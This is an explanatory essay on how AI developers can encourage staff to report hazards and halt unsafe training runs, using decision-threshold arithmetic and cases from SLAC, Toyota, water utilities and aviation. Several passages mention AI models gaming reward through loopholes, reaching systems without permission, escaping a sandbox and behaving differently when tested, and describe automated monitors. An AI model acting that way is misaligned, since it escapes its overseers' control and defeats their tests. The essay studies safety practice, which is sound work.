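# Incentives for Reporting Hazards and Halting Unsafe Work in AI Development

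## What are reporting and halting in AI development?

Companies that build large AI models depend on their own staff to notice when something is going wrong. An engineer may see a machine open an unplanned connection, or a tester may find that a model behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. Staff can report such problems, which means telling someone who can act, inside or outside the company, about a hazard or a breach of rules. Sometimes they can also halt the work, which means stopping or suspending a training run, a test or a release because it may be unsafe.

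Oil platforms and nuclear sites have written rules for reporting hazards and halting unsafe work, and much of the vocabulary comes from places like these. The comparison with AI is loose. A worker who sees a danger on an oil platform is often standing next to it, while the danger from an AI company's work falls mostly on people elsewhere, and hardly anyone outside the company can see it for long stretches of a model's development.

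### From pre-training to release

A large AI model consists of a vast collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to a user's input. A training program adjusts these weights repeatedly during a long computation called a training run. Engineers save the state of the run at intervals so they can pause it and later resume from a saved copy. Stopping a run delays the work and leaves expensive machines idle, but it rarely destroys what the model has learned.

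In pre-training, the first stage, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, images or other data until it has picked up general patterns. This takes weeks or months on very large numbers of specialised chips, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The people who collect and filter the data and those who keep the machines running are best placed to notice hazards at this stage. They might find, for instance, that someone has planted harmful material in the data, which *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns can undermine a model's safety training. The company can remove a dataset, postpone the run or pause it midway. Companies do delay training for safety reasons, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A model in pre-training mostly predicts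 data and does not take actions, so staff can usually wait until a meeting to raise a warning.

That is less true of reinforcement learning, which follows. The model attempts tasks, and a scoring system rewards good results and penalises bad ones. If the tasks involve software, the model may run code and use tools, normally inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep it away from the internet and the company's other systems. A model can learn to collect reward through a loophole instead of doing the task, or it can reach systems it has no permission to access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) places these runs among the company's highest-risk work because they can combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and networks. Researchers who design the tasks, security staff and the engineer on call may each see part of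 a problem, often after an automated monitor has flagged it. They can pause the whole run, or they can withdraw one faulty task or cut the model's tools off from the network while everything else continues.

Testers, some of them from outside the company, measure what the model can do and whether it stays within its limits. A test can reveal a dangerous ability, and it can itself be dangerous if it is badly isolated. Testers may be able to stop a test or argue for holding back the next stage. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a clean result may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A tester may have to report that she no longer trusts the test, which is harder to communicate than a failed test.

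Many models are then used inside the company that made them, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls internal deployment and treats as a key source of both benefit and risk. Employees may give the model privileged access that no customer would get. The public can see and complain about a released product that misbehaves, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use faces no such outside pressure and that governments have little view of it. The staff who work with the model every day may be the only people able to notice a hazard. They may also see things the testers could not, since OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. At this stage the company can stop a single session, suspend one team's access or withdraw the model from everyone.

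Release is the last stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release, restricted access and hosted access, in which the model stays on machines that the provider controls. A provider can withdraw a model it hosts, but a company that publishes the weights for anyone to download cannot, and it will struggle even to trace the copies. After release, users, outside researchers and journalists can also spot hazards, but the last chance to halt an open release falls to people inside the company, before the weights are published.

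### Telling a manager, using a channel, going outside, stopping the work

An employee who sees a hazard at any of these stages can respond in four ways, which people often conflate when they discuss "speaking up."

The most ordinary way to report a hazard is to tell a manager, which takes a minute and needs no procedure. The manager then has to resolve it. For example, a stop-work notice from the US Department of Energy, whose contractors run nuclear sites, leaves it to the responsible supervisor to resolve a reported hazard. The weakness is that the same supervisor may also have to meet the deadline.

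A formal internal channel, such as a hotline, a designated safety officer or a board committee, avoids that weakness and leaves a record that somebody received the warning. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with evaluators who work inside AI developers, suggests that concerns go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, to an independent oversight body if they are especially serious or remain unresolved, and to a government body in exceptional cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also mentions boards and designated government bodies as possible recipients, as well as channels that can keep the sender anonymous.

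When someone reports a hazard to a regulator or to the public, the company no longer controls how the matter is handled. Workers at Energy Department sites can anonymously request an official investigation, according to a Department of Energy (2024) poster that employers must display. OSHA, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, cautions employers that their anti-retaliation programmes must not discourage staff from reporting externally. External reports can work where internal ones have failed, but they are slow. A regulator has to understand the system before it can act, and a newspaper has no power to shut the system down.

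In all three cases the employee passes the decision to somebody else, whereas an employee who halts work makes it herself. Stop-work authority is a rule that lets a worker halt an activity she believes is unsafe without a manager's permission. Under the US rule for offshore oil and gas, in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), everyone on the facility has both the authority and the responsibility to stop work that creates an imminent danger. Anyone who receives the order must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the job makes sure the work stops in an orderly and safe way. The individual with ultimate authority over the facility, not the worker who called the halt, decides when work resumes and must record that decision in writing.

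So a halt settles only temporarily whether work continues. After a report, work continues unless somebody decides to stop it, whereas a halt keeps work stopped until somebody decides to restart it. People disagree about who should make that decision. United Steelworkers (2022), the North American union, wants work to stay stopped until the workers, the union and management are all satisfied that the hazard has gone.

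Even strong supporters of stop-work authority see it as a backup. The same union says it should never be the primary way to address hazards, because removing the hazard or engineering it away works better. In AI development, the equivalent would be a sandbox that reliably contains the system. The Energy Department's worker-safety rule, also in the eCFR, provides stop-work procedures for workers who reasonably believe that the danger is imminent and that normal reporting would take too long. The rule separately lists the right to decline a task, which does not oblige anyone else to stop.

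These rules do not fit AI well because they mainly cover death, serious physical harm and, offshore, serious environmental damage. A model that leaks data or breaks into another company's computers may cause none of these, at least not directly or soon. An AI company that wanted stop-work authority would have to write its own list of dangers, and its staff would probably disagree about borderline cases, as workers in other industries do. Safety+Health, a workplace safety magazine, notes that a condition one person considers unsafe may be acceptable to another.

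All four acts expose the employee to retaliation, which is harm imposed on someone for reporting or halting, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of pay. The test in OSHA's *Know Your Rights* is whether the harm would dissuade a reasonable employee from raising a concern. Dismissal meets this test. Leaving someone out of important meetings or falsely accusing her of poor work can also meet it, but these are much harder to prove. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) finds that retaliation was common among the whistleblowers it examined and that fear of it deterred people. Safety+Health lists other reasons workers hesitate to stop a job, including wanting to get it done, reluctance to contradict a supervisor, and knowing that another department will have to make up the lost production.

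### Needless halts and missed halts

Anyone deciding whether to stop work can make two kinds of mistake. A needless halt stops work over a suspected hazard that was not real, and a missed halt lets work continue when the hazard was real.

People get hurt when necessary halts are missed. A single needless halt is often harmless, but repeated ones use up machine time and people's evenings, and they delay useful work, which may include safety research. They also make people trust the next warning less, and a team that has come in for nothing several times will come in more slowly. OpenAI describes the same tension in the automated monitor it built for long-running models. The monitor can pause a session and let the user decide whether to continue. The first version was deliberately conservative, and the company has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguard.

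Needless halts are also easier to see than missed ones. After a needless halt, the investigators find nothing and everybody knows who halted the work. A missed halt may come to light months later or never. A halt that did prevent harm can also look needless afterwards, because the harm did not happen. A company that simply counts its mistakes will therefore tend to overcount needless halts and undercount missed ones.

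A halt can therefore be needless without being careless. Over-triggering means reporting or halting on evidence too weak to meet the halting threshold, which is the probability of a real hazard above which stopping is better, on average, than carrying on. Someone who stops a run on strong evidence has not over-triggered, even if the evidence turns out to have an innocent explanation and the halt was needless. Stopping a run on a whim is over-triggering even when the hazard turns out to be real and the halt is useful. Even a workforce with perfect judgement would call some needless halts, because it has to act before it knows whether a hazard is real.

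### An engineer on a Friday night

In a hypothetical example, an engineer is on call for a reinforcement-learning run in which a model practises writing and running software inside a sandbox. Late on Friday night, she notices the training machines sending small bursts of data to an address she does not recognise.

She knows that the sandbox should block outside connections, and that the bursts began after her team loaded a new batch of tasks that afternoon. The run otherwise looks healthy. She remembers that the last strange traffic came from a logging tool a colleague had installed without telling anyone. She does not know what the bursts contain, or whether they come from the model's code, the software around it or an intruder. Her manager is not answering the phone. A security specialist is on call but has never worked with these machines.

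Her options are roughly these:

- She can keep watching and collect evidence. If the traffic is harmless this costs nothing, and if it is not, data keeps leaving while she reads logs.
- She can send her manager a message. The manager will probably read it in the morning, and the run will continue until then.
- She can page the security specialist through the company's formal channel. That brings in somebody with the power to act, who will most likely begin by asking her what she thinks.
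- She can contact a regulator or a journalist. Tonight this is close to useless, as she cannot yet say what has happened and no outsider could stop the machines before morning. It would make more sense later, if the company buried what she found.
- She can halt the run herself, or cut only its outside connections. The narrower step is cheaper, but whatever found one way out may find another. She also has to stop things in good order, because a hasty shutdown could erase what investigators need.

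She can combine these, and paging security while preparing to pause the run seems better than any of them alone. But each mistake harms different people.

| What happens | Cost to the engineer | Cost to colleagues and the company | Cost to people outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| She halts the run, and the traffic came from a logging tool (needless halt) | An awkward Monday, perhaps a reputation for panicking | Idle machines, a delayed run, a spoiled weekend for whoever comes in | Almost none |
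| She keeps watching, and the model's code was getting into outside systems (missed halt) | Blame, if anyone traces the failure to her | Repairs, lost trust, possibly a much longer stop later | The damage itself, to people who had no say |
| She messages her manager and goes to bed, and the hazard was real (missed halt) | Probably little, since she did report it | The same, with some of the blame now on the manager | The same damage |

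If she thinks only of herself, messaging her manager looks like her best option. It protects her however things turn out, but it leaves everyone outside the company as exposed as if she had seen nothing. Firm protection from retaliation would make halting the run less risky for her. A large bonus for every halt, or a harsh penalty for every missed hazard, could make her halt too readily. She would stop the run for any unfamiliar address, because the company pays for the idle machines.

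The company can also decide part of the question before Friday. Under the procedure that OpenAI describes for its most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams have a short fixed time to establish that an alert is false, and if they cannot, they should pause the activity. A rule like that leads to some needless halts but fewer missed ones, and the person on call needs less courage to follow it. Because the engineer cannot show tonight that the traffic is harmless, the rule would justify a pause without her having to prove that the traffic is dangerous.

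## When is a halt justified, and when is it one too many?

The engineer on Friday night has to decide before she knows what the traffic is. She can still decide sensibly by weighing how likely the hazard is against the loss each mistake would cause. Let q be the probability that the hazard is real, given her current evidence. Let C be the total loss from a needless halt. Let L be the net loss that a needed halt averts, meaning the damage it prevents minus the loss from stopping.

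If she halts, she averts L with probability q and wastes C with probability 1 − q. Halting is better on average when qL is greater than (1 − q)C, which rearranges to:

q > C / (C + L)

The right-hand side is the halting threshold. The dollar amounts and probabilities in the worked examples about AI companies are invented, and real ones could easily differ by a factor of ten. With C at $5 million and L at $500 million, the threshold is 5/505, or about 1%, so the engineer should stop the run even if she is 97% sure the traffic is harmless. At q = 3%, she gives up an expected $4.85 million to avoid an expected loss of $15 million.

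The same formula exists in medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, which gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. That probability depends only on how the benefit of treating a sick patient compares with the harm of treating a healthy one. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses the formula to explain why the body's defences, such as panic and vomiting, so often respond when there is no threat. If fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, an animal should flee from any noise with at least a 1% chance of being a lion. For noises right at that threshold, 99% of flights will be false alarms. Nesse applies this figure to all the flights, but the overall share is lower because the animal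 will also flee from some noises that are very probably lions. Most justified halts may likewise prove needless.

Over-triggering means halting when q, on the evidence available at the time, is below C / (C + L). If the engineer stops the run at q = 0.5%, she saves an expected $2.5 million at an expected cost of almost $5 million, so she has over-triggered, whatever the traffic turns out to be. If she lets the run continue at q = 10%, the expected loss is more than $45 million. Failing to stop when she should can cost $500 million, a hundred times the most that a single unnecessary halt can waste.

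Djulbegovic and colleagues stress that the medical version of the formula applies when no further test is available, whereas an engineer can often learn more by waiting. The formula also assumes that halting prevents all the damage. If half the data has already leaked, a halt averts only half the damage and the threshold roughly doubles. L should also include harm to people outside the company. A company that would bear only $50 million of the $500 million has its own threshold of about 9%, so it might reprimand someone for a halt at 3% that was well worth it for everyone combined.

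A subtler mistake is to count the same doubt twice, which Djulbegovic and colleagues warn about in medicine. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model's code is reaching outside systems, and that one such escape in ten would cause the $500 million loss. She can set q at 20% and L at about $50 million, which gives a threshold of about 9%, or set q at 2% and L at $500 million, which gives a threshold of about 1%. Either way, q is above the threshold and she should halt. If she compares 2% with 9%, she has counted the one-in-ten chance twice and will wrongly carry on.

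### Why most alarms can be false

Hazards serious enough to stop a run are presumably rare, and when a hazard is rare, even a good alarm is usually wrong when it goes off. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a real hazard, and an alarm detects 90% of real hazards but also goes off in 5% of harmless runs. In 10,000 runs, the alarm will catch nine of the ten real hazards and raise about 500 false alarms, so only about 1.8% of alarms will be true.

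Although only 1.8% of alarms are true, that is still above the 1% threshold, so a company that stopped for every alarm would save money. The needless halts would cost about $2.5 billion, and the nine needed ones would avert $4.5 billion in losses. But if the alarm went off in 10% of harmless runs instead of 5%, only 0.9% of alarms would be true, and stopping for all of them would cost more than it saved.

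Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, did this calculation for a small computer network. He assumed a million log records a day and two attempted break-ins, each of which left traces in about ten records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be true, a detector that caught every break-in could wrongly flag at most one in 100,000 harmless records. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be true, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to them. He did not measure this, but if he is right, C should also include the weaker response to the next alarm.

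Real figures for AI are scarce. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* (2026) describes an automated monitor that reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions inside OpenAI over about five months. Roughly 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because testers had deliberately provoked them, and none triggered the highest level. Alerts were very rare, but the counts exclude any hazards the monitor missed, so nobody can work out from them how common hazards are.

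Judging people by their hit rate, the share of their halts in which the hazard was real, can be misleading. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows why with a hypothetical example in which police officers search any driver who is at least 10% likely to be carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying it, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50%, although the officers apply the same threshold to everyone. The paper also analyses 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and finds that the problem can distort results in practice.

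The same could happen with two teams at an AI company. One team has clear warning signs, so each run looks either almost certainly fine or 60% likely to be dangerous. The other team's signs are ambiguous and never indicate more than a 2% chance of danger. If both teams halt whenever the chance is at least 1%, the first will be right in 60% of its halts and the second in at most 2%, even though neither has over-triggered. A good hit rate can also hide over-triggering. Someone who calls five halts at 60% and five at 0.2% will be right about 30% of the time, even though half of her halts were unjustified.

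A low hit rate therefore does not by itself prove that people halt work too readily. To judge that, a reviewer would have to know how strong the evidence looked at the time of each halt. Simoiu and colleagues estimate thresholds statistically, but they had data on millions of traffic stops, and an AI company may have only a handful of halts a year.

### What the halt costs the person who calls it

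So far the engineer has been weighing everybody's costs. Her own are different. Let k be her personal cost if she halts and is wrong, r her reward if she is right, and m her own loss if she lets an accident happen. If she cares only about herself, she halts when q(r + m) is greater than (1 − q)k, so her private threshold is:

k / (k + r + m)

Suppose a needless halt would cost her $50,000, perhaps as a one-in-ten chance of losing a promotion worth $500,000. She gets no reward for being right, and an accident would cost her $10,000. Her private threshold is 50/60, or 83%. When q is between 1% and 83%, stopping the run would benefit everyone together but leave her worse off. At q = 50%, halting is worth almost $250 million to everyone together and costs her an expected $20,000.

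The company can lower her threshold by reducing the penalty or raising the reward, but one costs much more than the other. In this table, m stays at $10,000.

| Her cost if wrong (k) | Her reward if right (r) | Her private threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $0 | 83% |
| $10,000 | $0 | 50% |
| $1,000 | $0 | 9% |
| $100 | $0 | 1% |
| $50,000 | $500,000 | 9% |
| $50,000 | $4.99 million | 1% |
| $1,000 | $90,000 | 1% |

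To lower her threshold to 1% by reward alone, the company would have to offer nearly $5 million. It could get the same result by cutting k, her penalty for being wrong, to about $100. Each dollar cut from the penalty saves $100 of reward, because L is 100 times C. This is a strong argument for protecting people before paying them, though an employer may find it hard to reduce k to $100 when much of the penalty is embarrassment or a colleague's lasting irritation.

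The model also assumes that everybody eventually learns whether the hazard was real. But a halt that prevents an accident can look needless. Suppose the company confirms only half of real hazards and treats the other half as needless halts. Even if the engineer is certain of the danger, she then faces a 50% chance of losing $50,000. That expected loss of $25,000 exceeds the $10,000 she would save by preventing the accident, so if she is purely selfish, she will never halt.

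Real engineers are not purely selfish. If an engineer gives just a tenth of a cent of weight to every dollar that others gain or lose, her threshold for halting falls from 83% to about 10%. The 83% therefore shows how far pay and penalties push against an employee's concern for other people, and should not be taken as a forecast of how people behave.

Paying a flat sum for every halt, right or wrong, is risky because a slight overpayment can reward needless halts. In this example, a payment of about $49,400 would put her private threshold at 1%. Another $600 would cover her whole cost of being wrong, and then every halt would pay, even one over a hazard she knew to be imaginary. No company could set the payment that precisely, because k differs from person to person. At $49,400, a colleague who would lose only $40,000 from a mistaken halt would profit from stopping work for no reason.

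### A thousand people who can stop the run

The more people who can stop a run, the more needless halts there will be, even if they all have good motives. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which every member wants what is best for everyone and can act alone. Each member estimates the value of acting, with some random error. The member with the highest estimate acts, and in a large group that estimate is probably too high. If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly deciding to act, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

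The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one member of a group can block something that needs everyone's cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. Stop-work authority is similar because one pessimist can halt work that everyone else thinks is safe.

Suppose 1,000 employees can halt a run, and each has a 0.1% chance of calling a needless halt in any month. Each would do so only about once in 83 years, but at least one needless halt would occur in 63% of months, or 86% if 2,000 employees could call one. With 1,000 employees, the company would average twelve needless halts a year, costing $60 million in total. The authority to halt would still pay for itself if it led to one needed halt every eight years that nobody would otherwise have called.

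Having more people who can halt a run also helps when the hazard is real. If ten people see the hazard and each has only a 20% chance of stopping the run, there is an 89% chance that at least one will.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their information, defer to a vote or an institution, or correct for the curse privately. To make this correction, someone who can block a project should imagine that she is the most pessimistic person in the group and that everyone else wants to go ahead, and then ask whether she would still block it. The correction can be large. In their model, if only one person can act, she should go ahead whenever her estimate of the benefit is above zero. If four people can each act, she should wait until her estimate is one standard deviation of the error above zero. For halts, the correction runs the other way, so she should require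 stronger evidence of danger before blocking the project.

This only makes sense if the others have seen the same evidence and could have acted on it. On Friday night the engineer is the only person looking at the traffic. Most of the other 999 colleagues are asleep, so the fact that they haven't stopped the run is no sign that they think it is safe. Errors may also not be independent. If a faulty dashboard misleads everyone, there will be fewer separate halts than the formula predicts, but asking colleagues will not expose the mistake. Bostrom and colleagues add that the problem is milder when people can undo the action, which is relevant here because a company can usually resume a paused run.

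They also raise an objection that bears directly on reporting. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. If he had deferred to his peers, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession. They reply that other pressures may already hold people back, so that the curse has sometimes moved the world closer to the right amount of independent action. An 83% private threshold would be one such pressure. Where employees are afraid to halt work, advising them to defer to the group would make matters worse.

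### What a second person's consent saves and misses

Requiring two people to agree before a run stops would prevent some unjustified halts, but it would also block some justified ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) describe this tradeoff for project approval in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*. Organisations that require two approvals accept fewer bad projects than those that require one, but they also reject more good ones.

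Suppose two people judge each run independently, and each is as accurate as the alarm above, recognising 90% of real hazards and wrongly wanting to stop 5% of harmless runs. Over the same 10,000 runs, with ten real hazards, the results would be as follows.

| Who can stop the run | Real hazards stopped | Needless halts | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, with no second reviewer | 9.0 | 500 | $2.0 billion |
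| Two people, who must both agree | 8.1 | 25 | $3.9 billion |
| Two people, either of whom can halt | 9.9 | 974 | $0.1 billion |

On these figures, requiring consent is clearly worthwhile because it prevents about 475 needless halts and misses roughly one more real hazard. Sah and Stiglitz offer a simple check, which is to ask whether the run should stop if the two people disagree. Here a split decision means only a 0.2% chance of a real hazard, which is below the 1% threshold, so the company should require both to agree. If one run in 100 were dangerous instead of one in 1,000, a split decision would mean a chance of about 2%, and either person should be able to stop the run alone.

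The answer also changes if people fear the personal consequences of a mistake. Suppose each person therefore stops only 20% of real hazards and wrongly stops one harmless run in 1,000. One person acting alone then catches two of the ten hazards, for a net benefit of about $950 million. If two must agree, they catch 0.4 of the ten, and the net benefit drops to $200 million. Requiring a second signature is useful where people halt too readily, but it prevents most of the justified halts where people are already hesitant.

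Some evidence suggests that real organisations behave as this model predicts. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) studied more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds. Funds that required more agreement among their managers bought fewer bad stocks and missed more good ones. However, a fund manager can normally disagree with a colleague about a stock without risking her job, and she can take a day to decide. Someone who gives a safety warning at an AI company may be risking their job, and data may keep leaking while they wait for others to consent. And if the security specialist begins by asking the engineer what she thinks, her answer will influence his opinion, so he will catch fewer of her mistakes than the table suggests.

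### When nobody knows the probability or the loss

The main weakness here is that the engineer cannot look up q, and her colleagues would disagree about L. Medical researchers have a similar problem. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning during breast irradiation* notes that in most applications nobody can measure the gain from a correct decision or the loss from a wrong one. Researchers therefore calculate the net benefit at many thresholds and check whether the conclusion changes.

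Much of the disagreement may not matter. Suppose one manager puts L at $50 million and another at $5 billion, so their thresholds are about 9% and 0.1%. Both should stop the run if the evidence points to a 15% chance of a real hazard, and let it continue if the chance is one in 10,000. They need to settle the argument only if the chance is between 0.1% and 9%. The same method applies to past halts. If a company called 40 halts and one was needed, the halts as a group were worthwhile for anyone whose threshold is below 2.5%, though some of them may still have been unjustified.

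Working backwards from a threshold to the relative harms it implies can also help. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a manager who refuses to stop a run below a 20% chance of a real hazard is treating a missed hazard as only four times as bad as a needless halt, or about $20 million in this example. She may well disagree with that valuation once someone points it out.

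The model fails when L is enormous. If a missed hazard might cost $10 trillion, the threshold is one in two million, and no engineer can tell a one-in-two-million suspicion from a one-in-twenty-million one. Almost any oddity would justify a halt, and the company would never finish a run. C is probably wrong as well, since a company that is always stopping may lose its safety research along with its other work. L also includes only the loss that the halt itself averts, which may be small if the company restarts the run without finding the cause. I would not trust the formula to settle such a case, and a company would do better to find out more about the hazard or contain the system more tightly.

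A rule like OpenAI's, which gives staff 30 minutes to clear a serious alert before they should pause, does not require anyone to estimate q. In effect it sets a very low threshold, but only when the monitor has already found a likely breach of a critical security boundary. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitor may take another 30 minutes to issue the alert, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after the monitor first detects something.

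Whether that wait is sensible depends on how fast the damage builds up. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting policies as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is costly, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless. Suppose the engineer's alarm has a 1.8% chance of being true, and half an hour of checking would clear 80% of false alarms and no real ones. Checking first saves an expected $3.9 million in needless halts. If 2% of the $500 million loss would occur during that half-hour, waiting costs an expected $180,000, so she should check first. If half the loss would occur in that time, waiting costs about $4.4 million, which is more than it saves, so she should stop the run and then investigate.

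## Do workers who may stop work do so?

The arithmetic so far assumed that people who can halt work will do so once it looks worthwhile to them. Whether they do varies widely between jobs. Some water-pipe crews hand a job back on most days and treat it as routine, while airline pilots still land from about 97% of the approaches that company rules tell them to abandon. Both groups have permission to stop, and hardly anyone in either expects a reprimand for it, so permission alone explains little. It seems to matter more whether people recognise the danger and whether stopping leads to a better way of doing the job.

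### Stopping a job at SLAC

SLAC is a physics laboratory in California that Stanford University runs for the US Department of Energy. Under SLAC's *Stop Work Procedure* (2025), every worker has the authority and the responsibility to stop work that threatens imminent danger. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The worker warns anyone at risk and asks the person doing the job to stop, taking care not to create a second hazard by startling them.
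2. That person must stop safely, even if the hazard is only a perceived one, and the two of them discuss it.
3. If they consider the danger imminent, the person who stopped tells their supervisor, who phones a central number and informs the head of the department.
4. The building manager puts the equipment in a safe state, with locks, labels or barricades if necessary. The news goes up to the laboratory's director and the Energy Department's local office.
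5. The supervisor fills in a form and makes sure nobody resumes work, while the department head follows up on any investigation.
6. Before a restart, the supervisor updates the list of hazards and controls. The department head, a safety coordinator and the chief safety officer then sign the form if they are satisfied, an associate director authorises the restart, and the building manager gives the final release.

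One person can stop the work, but five have to sign before it resumes.

Lesser hazards involve far less paperwork. The two workers check whether the job is still within its plan and whether the existing precautions cover the hazard. If they can settle the matter on the spot, they carry on. Otherwise the supervisor resolves it and reauthorises the work, usually without involving a director. This simpler process keeps small halts easy, but it also gives people a reason to describe a serious hazard as a small one, to avoid having to collect five signatures.

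The worker who called the halt does not sign the form. Anyone involved who thinks the restart is unjustified can appeal, but the appeal goes to the associate director and the chief safety officer, who have both just approved the restart. Departments need to keep the completed forms for only 90 days. Unless SLAC records its halts elsewhere, it will struggle to learn how often people stop work or how often they were right to.

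### Toyota's cord

Toyota uses a much smaller kind of halt on its assembly lines. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes the company's description. A worker who notices anything abnormal pulls an overhead rope or presses a button, which lights a numbered lamp on a signboard called an andon. A supervisor hurries over to help while the line keeps moving to the next "fixed position", the point at which everyone has finished one complete job. If the supervisor can clear the problem before then, another pull cancels the stop and the line never halts. Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012), written after a visit to a Toyota factory in Japan, says it is more accurate to call the cord a way to signal a problem than a way to stop the line.

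The cord therefore combines a report with a halt. Pulling it calls for help, and the line stops unless the problem is solved in time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts has much the same structure. A worker who pulls the cord need not be sure something is wrong, because a second person will check before any costly stoppage. Even if most pulls are false alarms, each takes only a minute or so of a supervisor's time.

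Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case on Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, reports that a worker there pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift on average, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) repeats a BBC figure of about 2,000 pulls a week at the same plant, compared with two a week at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan. The two Kentucky figures probably measure different things, because a few hundred assembly workers each pulling the cord a dozen times a shift would produce well over 10,000 pulls a week.

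Lean Blog attributes the gap between Toyota and Ford to trust at one company and fear at the other. That may be right, since workforce size can't explain a thousandfold difference. But the Ford plant had only just opened, and the comparison leaves out what workers at each plant were supposed to pull the cord for and how many of Toyota's pulls were needless. A high count shows that workers are willing to pull the cord, but not that they pull it at the right times.

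An AI training run has no assembly stations, but its next checkpoint, when it saves its state, would be a natural fixed position at which to stop. Waiting until then would suit a strange reading on a graph better than data leaking from the sandbox, because a leak, unlike a badly fitted car door, can get worse during the wait.

### Crews that hand jobs back

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes workers who found it easy to stop work, which most stop-work policies treat as a difficult act that takes courage. One of the researchers spent three months at a water utility, where he rode along with six repair crews, ten operators in all, and watched when they stopped. On more than half of the days he observed, a crew stopped at least one job. Operators who worked alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs.

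These numbers need some care because they include every case in which a crew considered or decided against finishing a job at the planned time with the usual crew. The operators mostly wanted a tool they did not have or a bigger crew, or they could see that the job would outlast their shift. Sometimes they did not want to cut off a neighbourhood's water around dinner time. Few would have called these safety decisions, although digging near a road is clearly more dangerous for a tired man with the wrong equipment.

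Stopping was easy mainly because the crew could hand the job back to the dispatchers, with a note of what the next crew would need. The dispatchers had often expected this and did not ask the crew to justify it. One operator dismissed the company's official safety motto as just something people say, but added that "stopping when you don't feel safe is actually how we do things".

The company's written procedures had much less influence. Crews had to complete a checklist before hazardous work and cancel the job if they could not meet every item, unless they got special permission. All but one of the crews said at least one of that day's checklists contained an item they could not meet. They did the work anyway, because any other crew would have faced the same problem. The researcher saw only one stop that matched a checklist. An operator realised that a job lay inside a rail corridor and asked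 for a railway observer, which the checklist required. He had not opened the checklist, but he knew the rule, and this time somebody could provide the observer.

Crews were more reluctant to stop when customers had no water, when no other crew was free, or when they had already dug a hole, which would be dangerous to leave open. Operators at the most remote depot often heard from the colleagues who had taken over their unfinished jobs. These operators talked more about the burden that stopping placed on others.

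Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, concluded from focus groups that stopping work depends on more than an individual's willingness. Havinga and colleagues summarise the study as finding that people hesitated when they feared others' reactions, disagreed about the risk or felt insecure in their jobs, and that a written policy helped because they could point to it as their reason. Havinga and colleagues also warn that such policies often turn the right to stop into a duty, so an employer can hold a worker responsible after an accident for not having stopped.

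A study of ten operators at one company cannot establish how workers elsewhere behave, and nobody measured whether handing over the jobs reduced injuries. Still, the explanation is plausible. An AI engineer who halts a run on Friday will see little point in doing so again if the run restarts on Monday in the same insecure sandbox. She would have more reason to halt it if another team could take over the run and move it to a more secure sandbox.

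### Pilots who land anyway

Pilots have a much clearer rule about when to stop. An approach is stable if the aircraft is on the correct path, at the correct speed and set up for landing by a certain height, often 1,000 feet. If it is unstable, the crew should go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away to try again.

Workers who may stop work rarely do so. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that 3.5% to 4% of all approaches are unstable, and that crews go around (abandon the landing) in only about 3% of those. An earlier study by the Foundation examined 16 years of accidents in which aircraft ran off the runway and concluded that going around would have prevented 83% of them.

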